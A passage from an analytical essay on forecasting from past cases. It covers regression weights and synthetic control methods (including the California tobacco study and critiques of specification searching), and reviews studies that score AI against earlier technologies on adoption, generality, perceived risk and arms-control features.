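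The reason for the charge is that a negative weight treats a past case as evidence about its mirror image. G has a concentration of 2 and a military value of 8, so its mirror image across the average of the eight technologies has a concentration of 8 and a military value of 2.5. If the relationship between these features and the chance of a limit is a straight line, G's lack of a limit implies that this imaginary technology would have an above-average chance of one, and the negative weight adds that result to the forecast. If the relationship is curved, the implied result may be wrong, and the possible error grows with the size of the weight and with G's distance from the average.

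Arbour and colleagues therefore divide a forecast's error into variance, the usual bias, and a second bias that comes from relying on a model that may not hold. Raising γ reduces this second bias but worsens the mismatch with the target. In a simulation with ten past cases and a target outside their hull, any penalty made the forecast worse when the true relationship was linear, but a moderate penalty gave the smallest error when it was curved.

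Nobody can tell from the past cases alone which of those situations applies to a real target, so Arbour and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for γ rather than looking for one correct value. The range runs from zero to the point where no negative weights remain, and they recommend reporting how the estimate changes across it. They also report the share of the total absolute weight that is negative. For the regression forecasts in this example, that share is 0 for T and 34 per cent for N.

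Arbour and colleagues use real data from a trial that compared methadone with buprenorphine in 1,271 people with opioid addiction. They estimate the difference in relapse for Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, a group with few participants in the trial. With almost no penalty on negative weights, the estimate was the same as a linear regression's and favoured methadone. As the penalty rose, the estimate moved towards zero, and at some settings it changed sign. They conclude that researchers should interpret estimates for these women with caution, and that a credible estimate needs data from a more representative trial.

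If the weights must add up to 1 and λ is very small, the method's forecast for N falls from the regression's 163 per cent with no penalty to 100 per cent with a prohibitive one. The prohibitive penalty puts all the weight on A, the point of the hull closest to N. Varying the penalty is less informative here than it was for the trial. It changes how much the forecast relies on the straight line, but it does not allow for the effect of concentration reversing, so the forecast never comes near 8 per cent.

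### Extrapolate, hedge or decline

King and Zeng accept extrapolation when theory or earlier evidence narrows the possible models to one. That condition is strict, but engineers and physicists meet it often enough. How far the forecast extends beyond the past cases also matters. In the example from Gilboa and colleagues, the target is one step beyond four evenly spaced and well-measured rates, so a forecast of 50 per cent seems reasonable unless there is a reason to expect a change there. They suggest that their formula could one day handle such cases by letting each past case support any general rule it roughly fits, as well as its own outcome. They add that the eligible rules would have to be limited to avoid overfitting.

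The trend for N arises because governments can police a few producers more easily than many. This supports a positive effect of concentration across the past range, but it doesn't clearly support the effect continuing beyond it. Once a single company makes nearly everything, hardly any producers are left to remove, so the effect might well level off. It could even reverse, if the country that controlled the supply had the most to lose from a limit and enough power to block one. Someone who knows the industry may have good reasons to expect one of these outcomes over the others, but those reasons are an inside view.

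A forecaster who can't choose between the plausible models can hedge by widening the range for a quantity such as cost, or by moving the probability of a yes-or-no outcome towards the models' average. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score (p − q)² higher than a forecast of q would have. Setting p to the average of the candidate values of q minimises this excess on average across the models. Giving equal weight to the three logistic models produces a forecast of 63 per cent for N. The equal weights are a judgement that the data on eight past technologies can't improve, so the forecaster should publish the individual forecasts of 99, 80 and 9 per cent along with the average.

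The remaining option is to give no number. Makers of global maps often leave Antarctica blank because their models have no support there, and Meyer and Pebesma want every map to show the area of applicability so that readers can see where else support is missing. Giving no number is better when readers would use the number in further calculations and forget where it came from. It is less useful to an official who has to decide this year whether to negotiate a treaty on N and who will rely on a hunch if given no number. For that official, 63 per cent with its three components is probably better than nothing, provided the forecaster says that it comes mainly from beliefs about producers and governments.

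More past cases would help more than either method. If a historian found even one past technology with a concentration of 12 or 13, its outcome would be the first direct evidence on whether the trend continues, levels off or reverses.

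## Can a blend of past cases stand in for a case with no close match?

A new case can lie well inside the range of past cases and still have no close match among them. None of the eight invented technologies has T's scores for supply concentration and military value, but a weighted average of several can match both exactly. One such blend is 37 per cent A, 56 per cent E and 7 per cent D. A and D came under a binding limit and E did not, so the blend gives T a 44 per cent chance of coming under one.

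Economists call a blend like this a synthetic control. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a combination of two other Spanish regions. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) reports that researchers have since used the method more than 5,000 times. Nearly all of them were estimating what would have happened without some policy or event, which is a different task from forecasting a new case.

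### Building a synthetic California

The standard example is California's tobacco programme, Proposition 99, which voters passed in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales fell afterwards, but they were already falling. The rest of the country was a poor guide to how far they would have fallen without it, because its sales per person in 1988 were about 27 per cent higher than California's. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, made a better comparison by blending other states.

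Abadie and colleagues first chose a donor pool, the set of cases from which a synthetic control may be built. The blend was meant to show California without its tobacco measures, so states that took similar measures had to be left out. They dropped four states that started large tobacco programmes before 2000, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states.

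They then chose seven features to match, including cigarette sales per person in three earlier years. The weights w₁ to w₃₈ are the ones that minimise

v₁(x₁ − Σwⱼx₁ⱼ)² + … + v₇(x₇ − Σwⱼx₇ⱼ)²,

where x₁ is California's value on the first feature, x₁ⱼ is state j's value, and each sum runs over the 38 states. No weight can be negative and the weights must add up to 1, so the result is always an average of real states.

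The numbers v₁ to v₇ determine how much a mismatch on each feature counts, and Abadie and colleagues used the data to choose these too. For each candidate set, they found the best weights and calculated the squared error between the blend's cigarette sales and California's from 1970 to 1988. They kept the set with the smallest error.

| Feature | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
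|---|---|---|---|
| Packs sold per person, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| Packs sold per person, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| Packs sold per person, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Price of a pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Beer per person (gallons) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Percentage of people aged 15 to 24 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Income per person (logarithm) | 10.08 | 9.86 | 9.86 |

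The best blend was 33.4 per cent Utah, 23.4 per cent Nevada, 19.9 per cent Montana, 16.4 per cent Colorado and 6.9 per cent Connecticut. The other 33 states got no weight. The blend matches California closely on everything except income, which was about 25 per cent higher in California. Income had a v close to zero because it did little to predict California's cigarette sales once the other features were included.

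After 1988, annual sales in the real California fell below those in the synthetic one. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person, or about 25 per cent, between 1989 and 2000, and was about 26 packs by 2000.

To see how unusual that gap was, Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests in which they pretended that each of the 38 donor states had adopted the programme in 1988, built a blend for it from the remaining states, and measured the gap that followed. Some blends fitted badly even before 1988. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales in the pool every year, so no average of other states could match it. To allow for this, the researchers divided each state's squared error after 1988 by its squared error before. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39. A state picked at random would have a 1 in 39 chance of ranking first, so the p-value is 0.026. Because California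 was not picked at random, this p-value describes how unusual its gap was and is not a strict probability that chance produced it.

### From missing histories to forecasts

Synthetic California's sales for 1999 are an average of what Utah, Nevada and the other three donor states sold that year, so nobody could have calculated them in 1988. In November 1998, for example, a legal settlement led tobacco companies to raise prices by 45 cents a pack across the country. Any effect on sales in the donor states also changed the blend, and a forecaster in 1988 would have had to predict the settlement to account for it.

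To use the method for a new technology, a forecaster needs donors whose later outcomes are already known. One way to get them is to line up technologies by age, so that the fifth year of an old one is compared with the fifth year of the new one. But the donors then come from different decades, so the blend includes the effects of wars and recessions in those decades and leaves out the effects of whatever is about to happen to the target.

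Klößner and Pfeifer (*Outside the Box*, 2016) used shifted donors of this kind to forecast US economic growth one quarter ahead. Their donors were copies of the growth series delayed by one quarter, two quarters and so on, up to 40. They blended the copies to match recent growth and used the blend's next value as the forecast. The table compares the lowest error from any version of their method with the errors of standard methods, in percentage points of growth.

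| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control, best version on each measure | 2.73 | 3.65 |
| Model based on recent growth and recent errors | 2.76 | 3.71 |
| Same growth as last quarter | 2.99 | 3.97 |
| Exponential smoothing (Holt-Winters) | 3.08 | 4.09 |

Klößner and Pfeifer reasonably call synthetic control competitive. It won 13 of their 27 comparisons, but its margin over the best rival in the table is only 1 or 2 per cent. They tried 180 versions of it against four standard forecasts, so the best version may be ahead by luck. They suggest using GDP forecasts for other countries as the donors instead, which would partly smooth out the errors in those forecasts.

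Later work has also connected forecasting with estimating what would have happened under a different policy. *Synthetic Control, Synthetic Interventions, and COVID-19 spread* (2020) builds models of this kind for both tasks. *Forecasting Algorithms for Causal* (2022) replaces the blend with N-BEATS, a neural network designed for forecasting, to estimate outcomes without a policy. It is less clear that such a network will do well on the small datasets common in social science.

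### Many exact blends for one target

More than one blend of past cases matches T exactly. The blend of A, E and D gives T a 44 per cent chance of a limit, but a blend of 53 per cent C, 21 per cent D and 26 per cent E gives it 21 per cent. Any mixture of these two blends also matches T exactly, so a forecaster could get any figure in between. A search of all the exact blends gives a wider range, from 7 to 64 per cent.

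| Exact blend for T | Forecast |
|---|---|
| C 0.67, F 0.27, B 0.07 (the lowest possible) | 7% |
| C 0.53, E 0.26, D 0.21 | 21% |
| E 0.58, A 0.33, B 0.08 | 42% |
| E 0.56, A 0.37, D 0.07 | 44% |
| A 0.48, G 0.36, D 0.17 (the highest possible) | 64% |

All five fit T's scores perfectly, so the quality of the fit can't decide between them. Abadie (2020), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that a computer may settle on a blend of distant cases even when a blend of close ones would fit equally well. He describes a remedy that he developed with Jérémy L'Hour, which is to minimise

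‖x − Σwⱼxⱼ‖² + λ Σwⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖².

Here x is the target's scores and xⱼ is donor j's. The first term measures the mismatch between the target and the blend, and the λ term penalizes the use of donors that are individually far from the target. With a tiny λ, the method chooses the exact blend whose members are closest to T, the one in the table that gives 42 per cent. With a very large λ, it puts all the weight on E, and the forecast is 0 per cent.

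Linear regression gives a different set of weights for T. They all happen to be positive, so its forecast of 39 per cent also comes from an exact blend, the one that spreads the weight most evenly. The closeness of 39 and 42 per cent is only mildly reassuring, because A supplies most of the chance of a limit in both blends. If A had not come under a limit, the forecasts would have been 15 and 8 per cent.

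### What a long history adds

Requiring a blend to match a long record of past outcomes as well leaves much less choice of weights. T's eight weights have to satisfy only three equations, one for each of the two features and one that makes the weights add up to 1. Each year of past outcomes adds another equation, so with five years, usually at most one blend fits exactly.

A long history can also make up for features that nobody recorded. Abadie and colleagues assume that, without the policy, the outcome for case i in year t is

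yᵢₜ = δₜ + θₜzᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ.

In this model, δₜ is a trend shared by all cases, zᵢ is the recorded features, μᵢ is the unrecorded ones, and εᵢₜ is chance. The features' effects, θₜ and λₜ, can change from year to year. A blend with the wrong unrecorded features might match California's sales by chance for a year or two, but it is very unlikely to do so for 19 years. Abadie and colleagues prove that if a blend matches the recorded features and the whole history, the bias has an upper limit that falls towards zero as the history gets longer.

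Pickett and colleagues show how matching on a short history can mislead. Suppose the target's true level is 1, every donor's true level is 0, and chance typically moves each reading up or down by about 1. With one past reading and plenty of donors, a perfect match is easy to find, but it will consist of donors whose readings happened to be high at the time. Their later readings will average 0, so the blend will be too low by 1 on average. Adding donors makes this overfitting worse because there are more chance matches.

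Very long histories also have a drawback, because the process that produces the outcome may change. Abadie therefore suggests giving recent years more weight.

New technologies usually have the opposite problem of too little history. For the question about T, even a long record would not help, because until a limit arrives, every technology has the same record of years without one. A forecaster could instead match a related series, such as the number of producers each year. That might work for a 20-year-old technology, but a two-year-old one has only two data points, and a blend could easily match both by luck.

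### Trying versions until one works

Abadie and colleagues hoped the method would make research more honest, because researchers can choose the donors, features and weights without looking at what happened after the policy, and can even publish the weights before the policy starts. But Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, point out that researchers often have all the data from the start and can try different versions until they get a significant result.

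They measured the risk with simulated data in which the policy had no effect, using seven common ways of choosing which past outcomes to match. A test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. But at least one of the seven versions gave a false positive up to 14 per cent of the time with 12 past periods, and still about 13 per cent of the time with 400.

Much of the trouble came from two versions, one that matched only the average of past outcomes and one that matched only three of them. Only one donor in the simulation should have received any weight, but in one set of runs with 12 periods, the version based on averages gave more than 80 per cent of the weight to the wrong donors. Ferman and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several other versions and dropping these two, which helps most when the history is long. But Kaul, Klößner and colleagues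 (2015) prove in *Synthetic Control Methods* that matching every past outcome makes all the other features irrelevant, however well they predict later outcomes.

Ferman and colleagues tried 14 versions of a study of Ecuador's oil and gas discoveries. All of them fitted the past well, but only two showed a significant effect on income. The California result was more robust. Of 14 versions, the eight with the closest fit gave effects of similar size, with p-values from 0.026 to 0.077. The original result, 0.026, is at the low end of that range, and a test that combined the well-fitting versions gave 0.077. The programme probably reduced smoking, but the size of the reduction is less certain. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025), which spreads the weight over more states, suggests that the standard blend overestimates the effect.

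Researchers can make some of the choices without noticing. In *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce the results of a well-known study of German reunification when they used different software or changed the order of the variables. More than one set of feature weights fitted equally well, and which set the software returned depended on such details. Pickett and colleagues note that the two most popular versions of the software, in R and Stata, also set the feature weights differently by default.

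Publishing the weights in advance is a weaker safeguard for a forecaster than for someone evaluating a policy, who can't yet know what will happen in the donor states. A forecaster who already knows how the past technologies turned out could pick weights that produce a preferred forecast, so they would have to commit to a rule for choosing the weights, preferably one that others have already used on other targets.

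### Averages of unlike cases

A blend can match a target well even if none of its members resembles the target. Abadie and colleagues give the example of a state whose population is 80 per cent White. An equal mix of a state that is 65 per cent White and one that is 95 per cent White matches it exactly. The mix will predict the outcome well if the outcome changes in a straight line with racial composition, but it may predict poorly if the relationship is strongly curved.

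T's blend of C, D and E has this weakness. D has the same concentration as T, but its military value is only 2, which offsets C's value of 9 in the average. The whole 21 per cent chance of a limit comes from D. If governments give up only weapons they don't much need, D's outcome is weak evidence about a technology with a military value of 7.

The usual answer is to limit the donor pool to cases fairly similar to the target. No blend of the three technologies nearest to T (A, C and E) matches it exactly. The closest is 62 per cent E and 38 per cent A, which misses T's scores by only 0.4 points and gives a forecast of 38 per cent. Accepting that small mismatch seems better than relying on D. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) applies a similar idea to California, using donors more similar to the state and spreading the weight among more of them.

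### When no blend fits

Abadie and colleagues advise against using a synthetic control when the fit is poor. Target N lies far outside the record, but the closest blend is still A alone, which gives a forecast of 100 per cent.

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, offer a compromise that corrects the blend with a regression:

forecast = Σwᵢyᵢ + [m(x) − Σwᵢm(xᵢ)].

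The first sum is the ordinary blend, and m is the outcome the regression predicts from a case's features. If the regression predicts a higher outcome for the target than for the blend, the method adds the difference. They recommend ridge regression, which pulls the slopes towards zero with a penalty. The larger the penalty, the closer the forecast stays to the ordinary blend and the less it extrapolates.

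When the blend fits exactly, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction can give some donors negative weights, as ordinary regression does, but a penalty limits how far the weights move from the original blend. Ben-Michael and colleagues found large gains in simulations, and used the method to estimate that the 2012 Kansas tax cuts substantially reduced economic output. They warn that it can do worse than the ordinary blend when past outcomes are very noisy, because it may fit the noise. Researchers still use this version, for instance in *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026).

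The correction doesn't fix the forecast for N. With no penalty, the regression puts N's chance of a limit 86 percentage points above A's, so the forecast rises from 100 to 186 per cent. Any finite penalty still gives a forecast above 100 per cent. The method is better suited to quantities such as sales or economic output, which aren't capped at 1.

### Abadie's conditions for use

Abadie lists conditions a study should meet, and most apply to forecasts too. The outcome should not be so volatile that chance hides what the researcher is trying to measure. The donors should be similar to the target and free of large shocks of their own, and events in one case should not affect the others. The blend should follow the target closely over a long period before the event.

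Abadie also recommends checking the blend on years whose outcomes are already known. In the study of German reunification, the blend for West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, with smaller shares of the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. When he moved the supposed date of reunification back from 1990 to 1980, the blend still followed West German income per person through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around the real date. Leaving out one donor country at a time did not change the conclusion.

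A forecaster can run the same checks on old technologies. For a technology from the 1960s, the forecaster could fit a blend to its first ten years, using only donors that were at least 20 years old by then, and compare the blend's next ten years with what happened. This would be practical for costs or production, which may have decades of annual figures, but much harder for treaties, where each technology supplies a single yes or no. For T, reporting that exact blends allow anything from 7 to 64 per cent is more honest than publishing one blend alone.

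## How have researchers scored AI alongside earlier technologies?

To calculate a base rate for AI as earlier sections did for T, a forecaster would need a table that scores AI and other real technologies by the same rule. Researchers have built parts of such a table. Some features are measured, such as the share of adults who use a technology or the number of job adverts that mention it, and anyone who repeats the measurement should get a similar figure. Others require judgment, such as how frightening a technology is or how easily an inspector could tell its military form from its civilian one. Researchers have scored AI on several measured features. On the judged features that matter most for treaties, they have scored past technologies but only described AI in prose.

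### How fast people adopted it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about their use of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In August 2024, nearly 40 per cent of adults aged 18 to 64 had used it, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the personal computer after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the journal article on the surveys, reports that the figure for generative AI was 45 per cent by late 2024.

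This comparison needs a starting date for each technology. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of the same research, counts from August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its first model; April 1995 for the internet, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. From those dates, generative AI took about two years to reach nearly 40 per cent adoption, the internet about five and the PC about 12.

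The start dates for the PC and AI mark products that went on to sell at least a million units or subscriptions, while the start date for the internet marks a change in policy. Other start dates would be defensible. Counting from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, AI would have taken about four years, close to the internet's five and still well ahead of the PC. AI also had the advantage of running on devices that most people already owned.

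AI's lead over PCs is smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28 per cent of employed people used AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25 per cent for PCs at a similar stage. In their working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming described workplace adoption of the two technologies as equally fast, and found that the early users of both had similar education and occupations. The journal article, which uses later data, describes AI's adoption at work as faster.

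Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses a different measure, adoption, to compare ChatGPT with older technologies. About 10 per cent of the US population used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 per cent did about six months later. The older figures count households rather than people, and Epoch AI warns that the two are not quite comparable. A household with one computer counts as an adopter even if only one member uses it, so the comparison probably understates AI's lead.

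Two past technologies are too few for a base rate. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled data on more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. They published the data in 2009, so someone would have to add generative AI and decide what counts as adopting it.

Fast adoption also doesn't necessarily mean large effects. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how much the structure of the US labour market had changed in each period since 1880, hoping to learn what AI might do. Steam power and electricity disrupted it dramatically. It changed least from 1990 to 2017, although the internet spread in those years. Because they measured change by period rather than by technology, their results can't be used to separate the effect of one invention from everything else that was changing jobs at the time.

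### Job adverts as a test of generality

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is a standard example. Researchers have usually identified such technologies decades later, from histories or patent citations. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis looked for earlier signs in about 200 million US job adverts from 2010 to 2019 (*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, 2022).

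They started with the lists of emerging technologies that the consultancy Gartner publishes each year, and kept the 21 that also appeared as skills in the adverts. They then calculated four measures for each one:

- how evenly its adverts were spread across industries
- how many of the adverts were for research jobs
- what share of the adverts were for research jobs
- how evenly the research adverts were spread across industries.

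They measured evenness across industries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has the same share and close to 1 if one industry has nearly all of it. Machine learning and five related skills, such as data science and data mining, often appeared in the same adverts, so machine learning represented all six in the main ranking, which left 16 technologies.

In 2019, machine learning ranked fifth, first, fourth and first on the four measures, while cloud computing ranked third, second, thirteenth and second. Machine learning has the better average rank, 2.75 against 5, but only because of the third measure, the share of adverts that were for research. Without it, both technologies average 2.33. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that it is unclear in theory whether the number of research jobs or their share matters more, and they do not rule out cloud computing, robotics or telecommunications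 as general-purpose technologies. Their conclusion that machine learning is relatively likely to be one seems reasonable, but the evidence distinguishing it from cloud computing is weak.

The result also depends on when the test is run. In 2010, only 7,255 adverts mentioned machine learning, compared with 152,002 in the first ten months of 2019, and they were concentrated in fewer industries. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that the same test in 2010 would not have singled out machine learning. A low score for a young technology is therefore weak evidence that its use will stay limited to a few industries. They make the same point about quantum computing, which ranked last for spread across industries.

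To check their measures, Goldfarb and colleagues used regression to predict how many patents each technology would have five years later, and how many patent classes those would cover. The job measures added information beyond earlier patents, more clearly for the number of patents than for the range of classes. This is useful evidence that the measures pick up something real, but patents are only another sign of generality, and they acknowledge that there is no objective threshold for calling a technology general-purpose. Their scores rank machine learning against other technologies emerging at the time, not against electricity or steam at the same age.

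### How the public rates it

Psychologists have asked people to rate technologies since the 1970s. In a 1987 article, Paul Slovic plotted hazards on two axes, how much dread they inspire and how unfamiliar they are. The axes summarise ratings on a longer list of features, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many people at once.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) has the largest dataset of this kind, with ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One group of 2,360 people rated the sources on nine features, and a separate group of 1,506 people rated how risky each one was overall. This is the only one of the studies of judged features that scored AI using the same questions as every other hazard.

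The evidence for the two-axis map of dread and unfamiliarity was weak. A single dimension, closely related to dread and fatality, accounted for most of the variation that the two main dimensions explained together. The second dimension added little more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not clearly match unfamiliarity. A chart that places AI on these two axes may therefore leave out other differences that affect how risky people think it is.

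Hussain and colleagues then used regression to predict perceived risk from the nine features and tested the model on held-out hazards. The features explained about 82 per cent of the variation. Adding data on which words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91 per cent, so the traditional list of features misses something, apparently including emotional associations and how often people come across the word.

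*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that such features leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained and that novelty matters little, which looks hard to reconcile with those figures. Part of the disagreement probably comes from averaging. Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard across many people, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Their model can therefore explain why people on average fear one hazard more than another without explaining well why some people fear AI and others do not.

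The outcome in this record is also an opinion, since the ratings of dread and fatality help predict how risky people think a hazard is, not how many people it will harm or whether governments will restrict it. Hussain and colleagues published the ratings, but their article did not discuss AI's position. They finished collecting data in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the people who rated AI may have had something quite different in mind from what they would today.

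### Weapons technologies and treaties

A government considering limits on a weapon needs to know whether it could catch the other side cheating, and what foreign inspectors might learn while checking. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, turn these concerns into two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They judge it from a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply. When integration is high, inspectors checking one weapon may learn secrets about many other systems.

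Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, as high or low on each feature. They split each of five technologies into two periods because its scores had changed, which gives 29 episodes. The table counts the episodes for which they list at least one arms control agreement.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
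| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
| High | High | 16 | 16 |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Low | High | 5 | 1 |

All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced an agreement, although in three of them the winners of a war imposed it on the losers. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the dead zone, because states need intrusive inspections but have strong reasons to refuse them. The only agreement in that row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions.

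AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone in their conclusion, without scoring it feature by feature. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the source code, and AI to become part of a great many military and commercial systems. They conclude that attempts to limit military AI will face insurmountable challenges, and suggest that governments focus on states' behavior rather than their capabilities.

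This placement is partly a forecast of AI's future features, and the history of other technologies shows how much features can change. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed after the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the United States wanted. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos and building larger rockets for space, and the two governments reached an agreement without inspections. With satellites, peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

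AI in general would probably not have qualified as a case under Vaynman and Volpe's selection rule. They included only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and left out technologies that serve as components or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity and stealth. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities. They had a good reason for this rule. Most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone with no agreement. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was, because states had little reason to limit them in the first place.

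The counts strongly support distinguishability but give much less support to integration. This matters for AI because Vaynman and Volpe consider both AI and nuclear technology hard to distinguish, and only integration puts them in different rows. Among the hard-to-distinguish episodes, three of the six with low integration had an agreement, compared with one of the five with high integration. If the four agreements had been distributed at random among those 11 episodes, at least three would have been in the low-integration group about 35 per cent of the time.

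The difference also depends on how Vaynman and Volpe grouped two cases. They score both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and widely used in the civilian economy, but they count the first as low integration and the second as high. If they had put both in the dead zone, two of five low-integration cases and two of six high-integration cases would have agreements, and the difference would nearly disappear.

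The historical documents are better evidence for integration than the counts are. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage within the nuclear industry but did not mention wider military secrets. In these two cases, at least, governments seem to have reasoned much as Vaynman and Volpe suggest.

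### Four precedents for governing AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people had already proposed copying how governments and researchers managed them, and also because they differ from one another. The table gives his scores.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
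|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Civilian and military uses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| High barriers to competing | yes | decreasing over time | no | no |
| Physical assets that governments can control | yes | yes | no | yes |

Vermeer lists AI's similarities to and differences from earlier technologies in prose and doesn't give it a column in his table. Like nuclear technology, AI has both civilian and military uses and takes great expertise to develop, and some people think it could cause a global catastrophe. But its end product is digital, like that of encryption. As in genetic engineering, AI's developers are often the first to warn of its risks, but they agree less about what those risks are.

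The comparison can depend heavily on one score in the missing column. If AI is risky, has both kinds of use and high barriers to competing, and needs chips that governments can control, it matches nuclear technology on all four traits. If governments can't control the chips, it matches nuclear technology and encryption on three traits each. If the barriers to competing also fall, it matches encryption on all four.

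The choice between those precedents matters because their histories were very different. Vermeer reports that only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, although dozens could have, and that one of the ten gave them up. US export controls on encryption, by contrast, failed to stop knowledge and software from spreading.

Vermeer treats AI as several technologies. He suggests that an international regime like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The internet's looser model may suit AI with minimal risks, and the model from genetic engineering may suit AI that is dangerous but accessible. He advises caution about copying the approach taken to encryption. Splitting AI up is sensible, but it leaves readers to score each kind themselves.

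### The studies side by side

The table brings together the five studies that come closest to placing AI and earlier technologies on common features.

| Study | Past cases | Features | Who scored them | Outcome | Where AI landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* | PC and internet | Measured: share of people using the technology, by time since launch | Survey researchers | None | Ahead of both in overall use |
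| Goldfarb and colleagues | 20 other emerging technologies | Measured: four statistics from job adverts | Calculated from the skills in each advert | Later patents, using regression | Machine learning 5th, 1st, 4th and 1st of 16 |
| Hussain and colleagues | 1,003 other hazards | Judged: nine ratings, including dread and controllability | 2,360 members of the public | Perceived risk, using regression | Rated, but not discussed in the article |
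| Vaynman and Volpe | 24 weapons technologies in 29 episodes | Judged: distinguishability and integration | The authors, from case studies | Arms control agreements, using case comparisons | No formal score; the dead zone, in prose |
| Vermeer | Nuclear technology, internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Judged: four traits, mostly yes or no | The author | Success or failure of governance, in prose | No formal score; depends on the kind of AI |

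Only Goldfarb et al. and Hussain et al. fitted a statistical model to an outcome. Vaynman and Volpe related their scores to outcomes systematically, but through case studies. An ordinary logistic regression on their 29 episodes would have had the same separation problem as the one on the eight invented technologies. Every episode with high distinguishability produced an agreement, so there would be no finite best-fitting slope for that feature.

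Among the studies that rely on judgement, only Hussain and colleagues report how consistent the scores were. About 47 people rated each hazard on each feature, and the averages had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 would mean that a new group of raters would give the hazards the same relative scores. Individual ratings are much less consistent. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

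R = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one person's rating. With R = 0.95 and n = 47, r is only about 0.29. A large group can therefore produce a dependable average even when any two of its members agree only loosely.

Specialists who follow written criteria should agree with each other more closely than members of the public answering a short question. Vaynman and Volpe provide a codebook that would let others repeat the scoring, but their article gives no figure for agreement between coders. Vermeer's scores come from a single author.

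Both of those studies cover biotechnology, which allows a rough check of their scores. Vermeer scores genetic engineering as having no dual use, noting that this describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for DNA experiments. He therefore counts dual use as a difference between genetic engineering and AI. Vaynman and Volpe score biotechnology as hard to separate into military and civilian uses both before and after 1953, but they put it in the same zone as AI only after that date, when they score its use in the civilian economy as high.

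## Which forecasts about AI can these comparisons support?

Studies that score AI alongside earlier technologies give forecasters some usable data, but with many gaps. A base rate calculated from these data is more reliable if AI lies within the range of past cases, its scores are stable, coders agree on them, there are enough cases for the number of features, and the cases are causally independent. AI does poorly on most of these criteria, but how much that matters depends on the outcome being forecast.

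### Five tests for AI as a target

AI is inside the range of past cases on some features. Vaynman and Volpe's record has five episodes in the row where they place AI. But the record has no column for how far a technology acts without a person directing it, or for how much it contributes to its own development, and either could put AI outside the range. No past technology could plan its own work or design its successor unaided, though some would score above zero on these features. A naval mine explodes without anyone deciding that it should, and engineers design new chips on computers.

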